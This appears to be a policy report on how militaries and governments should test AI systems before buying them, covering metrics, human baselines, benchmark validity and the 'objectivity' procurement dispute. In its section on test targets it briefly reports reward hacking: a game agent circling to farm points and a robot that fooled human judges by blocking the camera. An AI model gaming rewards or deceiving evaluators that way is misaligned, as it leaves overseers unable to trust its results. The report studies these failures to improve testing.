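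Critics object that an assurance case invites selective evidence, because the people preparing it start with the conclusion that the system is acceptable and look for support. One example is the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006, which killed 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 official review found that the safety case had missed the fire hazard that probably destroyed the aircraft. The people preparing the case had widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe, because it had flown for 30 years.

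Defenders reply that a vendor can also be selective with a plain list of test results, and that a written argument shows reviewers which step to challenge. This is convincing only if reviewers can see what the vendor left out. If a vendor ran ten days of flight trials but cites only seven, reviewers need the results from the other three. A buyer can require a register of every test, set the claims and pass marks before testing, and pay a separate team to write the strongest case against the system.

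### Matching the amount of testing to the harm

Kapusta and colleagues define risk as a combination of how severe a mishap would be and how probable it is. A buyer can use the same two factors to decide how much to test. Suppose an air force will use the launcher finder 10,000 times a year and decides how many harmful errors it could tolerate in each kind of work:

| Use | Tolerable errors a year | Highest error rate | Independent trials without an error |
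|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting an archive | 500 | 5% | 59 |
| Choosing which pictures analysts see first | 50 | 0.5% | 598 |
| Recommending strikes | 1 | 0.01% | 29,956 |

An afternoon of testing may be enough for the archive. For strikes, the air force probably cannot run enough realistic trials, so it should look for ways to reduce the harm. If reviewers catch 80 per cent of wrong recommendations, the system could make five errors a year for each one that gets through, and the number of trials needed falls to 5,990. Testers would then also have to show that reviewers catch 80 per cent of errors, including those that are hard to spot.

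Some safety standards already tie their testing recommendations to the harm a failure could cause. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing of safety-related software, most strongly at its highest safety level. Ashmore (2014), who worked at Britain's defence laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that measuring reliability is important for showing that risks are as low as reasonably practicable. Ashmore adds that such measurement won't be practical for every system, so standards are unlikely to require it. A buyer who only follows the standard may therefore miss chances to reduce risk where measurement is practical.

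A buyer can also compare the cost of a test with the value of what it might reveal. *Adaptive Test & Evaluation via Bayesian Decision Theory* (Ferry, Crookston and Ahmed, 2024) gives the example of a system that costs $400 million to build and is worth $1 billion if it is good and nothing if it is bad. If the two are equally likely, building it without a test has an expected value of $100 million. A $20 million test that reveals which it is raises the expected value to $280 million, because the buyer would then build only a good system.

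In this example, the test is worth its price if the chance that the system is good is between about 3 and 95 per cent. The buyer should reject the system if the chance is lower and build it without further testing if the chance is higher. Ferry and colleagues acknowledge that real test programmes are less flexible. Organisers book test sites and crews long in advance, so stopping early may save little. Officials also find it hard to put a value on what they want from a system.

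The example also assumes that a bad system is merely useless. If it also caused $2 billion of harm, the lower limit would stay at about 3 per cent, but the upper limit would rise from 95 to about 99.2 per cent. The buyer should then build without a test only when almost certain that the system is good.

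## How does the choice of test target decide which system passes?

The result of a test depends on what the testers measure, however many trials the buyer pays for. Suppose the air force tests three systems for detecting launchers on pictures of the same 10,000 vehicles. Of those vehicles, 100 are launchers, and 20 of the launchers appear in pictures taken at night.

| | System A | System B | System C |
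|---|---|---|---|
| Launchers found | 90 | 60 | 80 |
| Launchers found at night | 12 | 11 | 15 |
| False alarms | 198 | 10 | 50 |
| Accuracy | 97.9% | 99.5% | 99.3% |
| Precision | 31% | 86% | 62% |
| Recall | 90% | 60% | 80% |
| Recall at night | 60% | 55% | 75% |

B is best on accuracy and precision, A on recall, and C on recall at night. The air force could therefore make any of them the only one to pass:

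| Requirement | Systems that pass |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of at least 99.4% | B |
| Precision of at least 80% | B |
| Recall of at least 85% | A |
| Recall at night of at least 70% | C |
| The last three together | None |

Each requirement sounds reasonable, so an official who wanted B for some other reason could get it without anyone falsifying a measurement.

One way to choose between the systems is to weigh misses against false alarms. If one miss is as bad as *k* false alarms, the total penalties are 10*k* + 198 for A, 40*k* + 10 for B and 20*k* + 50 for C. B is best if *k* is below 2, C if it is between 2 and 14.8, and A if it is above 14.8. An air force that considers one miss as bad as ten false alarms should therefore buy C. C's lead at night is less certain, because it found only three more launchers than A. The 95 per cent interval for C's recall at night runs from 53 to 89 per cent.

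### How a target changes the product

So far, the three systems have stayed the same, but vendors build systems to meet requirements. The Department of Defense's AI guidebook gives the hypothetical example of a chemical-weapons detector built by a contractor whose incentives depend on catching a high share of attacks. Training will then penalise misses heavily, and false alarms may increase until the detector is useless. If it samples the air every ten minutes, raising the false-positive rate from 0.1 to 5 per cent would increase false alarms from about one a week to seven a day, and soldiers would soon stop putting on their gas masks when it goes off.

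The department considers such mismatches common. It wants testers to find out what developers are trying to maximise and what incentives the contractor has. It also suggests that developers train several trial models with different penalties for each kind of error. Commanders could then see the available trade-offs before anyone sets the requirement.

A system can also earn a high score without doing its task, which researchers call reward hacking. *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (Clark and Amodei, OpenAI, 2016) describes a program that learned to play a boat-racing game. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers used those points as the reward. The program found a lagoon where it could circle endlessly and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, but the program scored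 on average about 20 per cent more than human players.

Human judges don't necessarily prevent this. In another OpenAI experiment, from 2017, people watched a simulated robot and judged whether it had grasped an object. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it.

Buyers often choose a target because the data for it already exist. In *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined software that American hospitals used to select patients for extra care. Its developers had trained it to predict each patient's medical costs, which are easier to find in records than the severity of a patient's illness. It predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients, so it would have passed a test on costs. But less money was spent on Black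 patients than on equally ill White patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. They estimated that removing this difference in illness at the same score would raise Black patients' share of the extra-care places from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

Vendors also have an incentive to sacrifice whatever the buyer does not test. If a contract covers only speed and daytime recall, a vendor may shrink the model to make it faster and lose recall at night without anyone noticing. The Department of Defense warns that optimising average performance can make the worst failures worse. Four respondents in GAO's survey reported no requirements matching the Responsible AI tenets, so their vendors had little contractual reason to spend money on them.

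### "As good as a human"

A requirement that a system find launchers "as well as a human" is ambiguous because human performance varies. Suppose ten analysts search the same pictures as the three systems, once when rested and once at the end of a night shift.

| | Launchers found, rested | Launchers found, end of a night shift |
|---|---|---|
| Best analyst | 95 | 86 |
| Average analyst | 82 | 70 |
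| Worst analyst | 64 | 48 |

System C, which found 80, did better than the average tired analyst and worse than the average rested one. Even System B, which found 60, did better than the worst tired analyst, so its vendor could truthfully advertise that it outperformed a trained professional.

The Department of Defense lists similar ambiguities in its guidebook, such as whether a system must match people's best performance or their average, and whether it must be less likely than people to do badly. It considers human baselines especially variable for the kinds of tasks buyers want AI to do. Machines also vary, but in different ways from people; for example, a model may fail suddenly because of a thin cloud, whereas an analyst gets worse over a long shift.

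The best baseline is usually the procedure the system would replace. Suppose two analysts now check every picture and each finds 82 per cent of launchers. If their misses were independent, together they would find 1 − 0.18² = 97 per cent. The real figure would be lower, because both would tend to miss the same well-hidden launchers, but it could still exceed A's 90 per cent. A usable requirement might be that the system finds at least as many launchers as the median pair of squadron analysts, in the same pictures and the same time, with no more false alarms.

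### Turning principles into measures

Testing a system against principles is harder than comparing it with people. In manual 5000.101, the Department of Defense instructs operational testers to evaluate systems against its five ethical principles. Two months after the manual took effect, the department acknowledged in its guidebook that measures for such principles "are not well established". The guidebook's list of the principles omits "equitable", although testers must still check data for unwanted bias.

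It is probably easier to test whether a system is governable than whether it is traceable. "Governable" means that people can detect and avoid unintended consequences and switch off a system that misbehaves. Checking that the system has an off switch would be a weak test. It would be better to plant 50 faults during a realistic exercise and count how many the operators stop before the system does any harm. The department thinks a well-designed test can easily show whether people have the information and practical control they need.

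"Traceable" means that the relevant staff have an appropriate understanding of the technology and how developers built it, and that others can audit the data sources and methods. If a buyer checks only that the vendor has supplied a model card, a short description of the model and its known weaknesses, a vendor could pass with two vague pages. Testers could instead give an outside engineer the vendor's records and 20 failures whose causes the testers already know, and count how many causes the engineer finds within a day.

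Any such measure is narrower than the principle, because operators might stop all 50 planted faults and still miss a kind of misbehaviour that no tester thought of. Without a measure, though, testers have only their own opinion for judging a vendor's assurance that its system is governable.

### The dispute over "objectivity"

In the Department of War's January 2026 strategy, Hegseth gave the CDAO 90 days to set benchmarks for "model objectivity" and make it a primary criterion for buying models. He argued that the military must not use models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers.

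Civilian agencies already had a similar policy. President Trump had ordered in July 2025 that language models bought by the government follow two principles. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies how to apply them:

- "Truth-seeking" models answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
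- "Ideologically neutral" models do not manipulate answers in favour of dogmas. Developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

Vought, who runs the White House budget office, set no pass mark. Agencies must ask vendors for documents such as usage policies and model cards. They can also ask for the results of the vendor's own bias tests, such as pairs of prompts on political topics. The policy exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply it to them where practicable. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements to support Trump's 'truth-seeking'* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's head of contracting policy sent buyers templates in October 2026 for putting the principles into contracts. The templates also rely on information from the contractor.

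There is a good case for testing for political slant, because a hidden slant in a model with millions of users could affect thousands of reports, and few readers would notice it in any one of them. Some critics of the policy accept part of this. Mark Dalton, quoted in the R Street Institute's *Tech leader*, agrees that military AI needs to be factually accurate. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, calls the principles great ones to aim for. Hickok's main example of a violation is xAI's Grok, which repeated a conspiracy theory about "white genocide" in South Africa and which the government kept using.

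Critics doubt that anyone can measure objectivity well enough to base purchases on it. Dalton asks what objectivity would mean when a model assesses an adversary's intentions or recommends which targets to strike first, and considers 90 days unrealistic for setting benchmarks. Contractors raised a related problem when the General Services Administration (GSA) proposed a government-wide contract clause. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that, according to one industry coalition, companies reselling or operating someone else's model generally cannot guarantee its neutrality.

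The two principles differ in how easy they are to test. Testers can measure truthfulness with questions that have known answers, and count how often the model admits uncertainty when the evidence is mixed. They can count wrong answers even if, as Hickok objects, language models have no mechanism for determining what is true.

Neutrality is only partly testable. Testers could ask a model for 200 speeches criticising one party and 200 matching speeches criticising the other. If it refused 30 of the first set and 6 of the second, the difference would be worth investigating. But the rule forbids developers from *intentionally* building in partisan judgments, and testers cannot tell from the model's answers what its developers intended.

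Equal treatment and accuracy can also conflict. If one party says crime rose last year and the other says it fell, a model that gives the official count will agree with one of them. A test that rewards equal treatment would count that answer as biased, while a test of accuracy would count it as correct. A buyer therefore needs a separate score for each, and should decide in advance which questions have a factual answer.

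According to the law firm Venable (2026), GSA removed an earlier draft's reference to diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma. That makes the wording less partisan but leaves "dogma" even vaguer. The law firm Alston & Bird says that the government could test models with secret benchmarks, and that a vendor whose model breaks the rules might have to pay part of the cost of removing it. Secret questions make sense because vendors cannot train on them. But if the scoring rules were also secret, a vendor might learn what the government means by neutrality only after failing the test.

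### Do AI benchmarks measure the right thing?

The same problem affects less political targets. A benchmark, which is a standard set of tasks with a scoring method, has construct validity if its scores are good evidence of the ability buyers care about. A test of "reasoning" has little construct validity if a model can pass it by memorising answers.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading research conferences. They found that:

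- 78 per cent of the papers defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested.
- Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.
- 53 per cent of the papers gave evidence of construct validity, and 32 per cent compared models with people.
- Only 16 per cent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results.

One example is a mathematics exam that pupils take without calculators. The exam's writers choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a high score does not show that a model can handle larger numbers. A quartermaster who needs to calculate fuel for 317 trucks might therefore learn little from the model's score.

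The review covers papers up to 2024, so newer benchmarks may be better. When two reviewers assessed the same paper, they agreed only moderately. Even so, the weaknesses are too common for a buyer to assume that a benchmark measures what its name suggests.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) summarises other research on misleading scores. Models may have seen the questions in training, and rewording a question or changing the names in an arithmetic problem can change results drastically. Companies have also reported results selectively on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta tested 27 private versions there before releasing its Llama 4 models.

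Kearns proposes combining many benchmarks in a statistical model that separates a few underlying abilities from model size and measurement error. This method predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than an earlier one that estimated abilities without accounting for measurement error. Kearns also found that some earlier estimates of general ability mostly reflected model size. Combining benchmarks is useful when their errors are unrelated. If they all use exam questions with convenient numbers, averaging 50 of them will not show how well a model handles less convenient numbers, such as 317 trucks.

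### Ways to set better targets

A buyer can set several minimum pass marks instead of using one overall score. On F1, a single score that combines precision and recall, B gets 0.71, C 0.70 and A 0.46. B would narrowly win despite missing 40 launchers, because its high precision offsets its low recall. If the air force instead required at least 75 per cent recall, 65 per cent recall at night and 50 per cent precision, only C would pass.

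Each extra pass mark makes it more likely that a good system will fail by chance. A system with a 95 per cent chance of meeting each of ten independent marks has only a 60 per cent chance of meeting them all. The test must therefore be larger, or the buyer must set minimum marks only for the few properties that matter most. Strict minimums can also exclude a system that narrowly misses one mark but is otherwise excellent. The Department of Defense expects programmes to allow some trades, in which a surplus on one requirement offsets a shortfall on another, if the mission can still succeed. Officials should write down the permitted trades before they see the results, or they may invent one to pass a system they favour.

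Buyers can also set targets with the people who will use the system. Few commanders could say how many false alarms are as bad as a missed launcher, but most could choose between the results for A, B and C. A commander who chooses C implies that a miss is between 2 and 14.8 times as bad as a false alarm. Consulting users takes up their time, and they may disagree. They may also overlook harm to others, such as the drivers of fuel trucks, so someone should represent those people.

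Finally, a buyer can keep the people who build or sell a system from controlling its test. The Department of Defense's independent test set does this, as does the NIST platform with exclusive data described in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* proposes that the department run its own benchmarks instead of relying on vendors, and add measures of how well people and AI work together.

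Independent testing costs money and takes skilled staff away from other work. Hickok accepts that evaluation may add time and cost to purchases, but argues that people's rights and safety matter more. Hickok interviewed more than 20 public buyers, who all agreed that evaluations should be independent. But these buyers don't have to find the money for it, so their agreement doesn't show that every purchase deserves the same effort.

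Vendors also find it harder to fix faults if they cannot see the test. A reasonable compromise is to publish the target, the metric, the pass mark and some sample questions, and keep the rest secret. But using an independent tester does not correct a badly chosen target. If the air force asked an impartial laboratory which of its three launcher finders was the most accurate, the laboratory would choose B.
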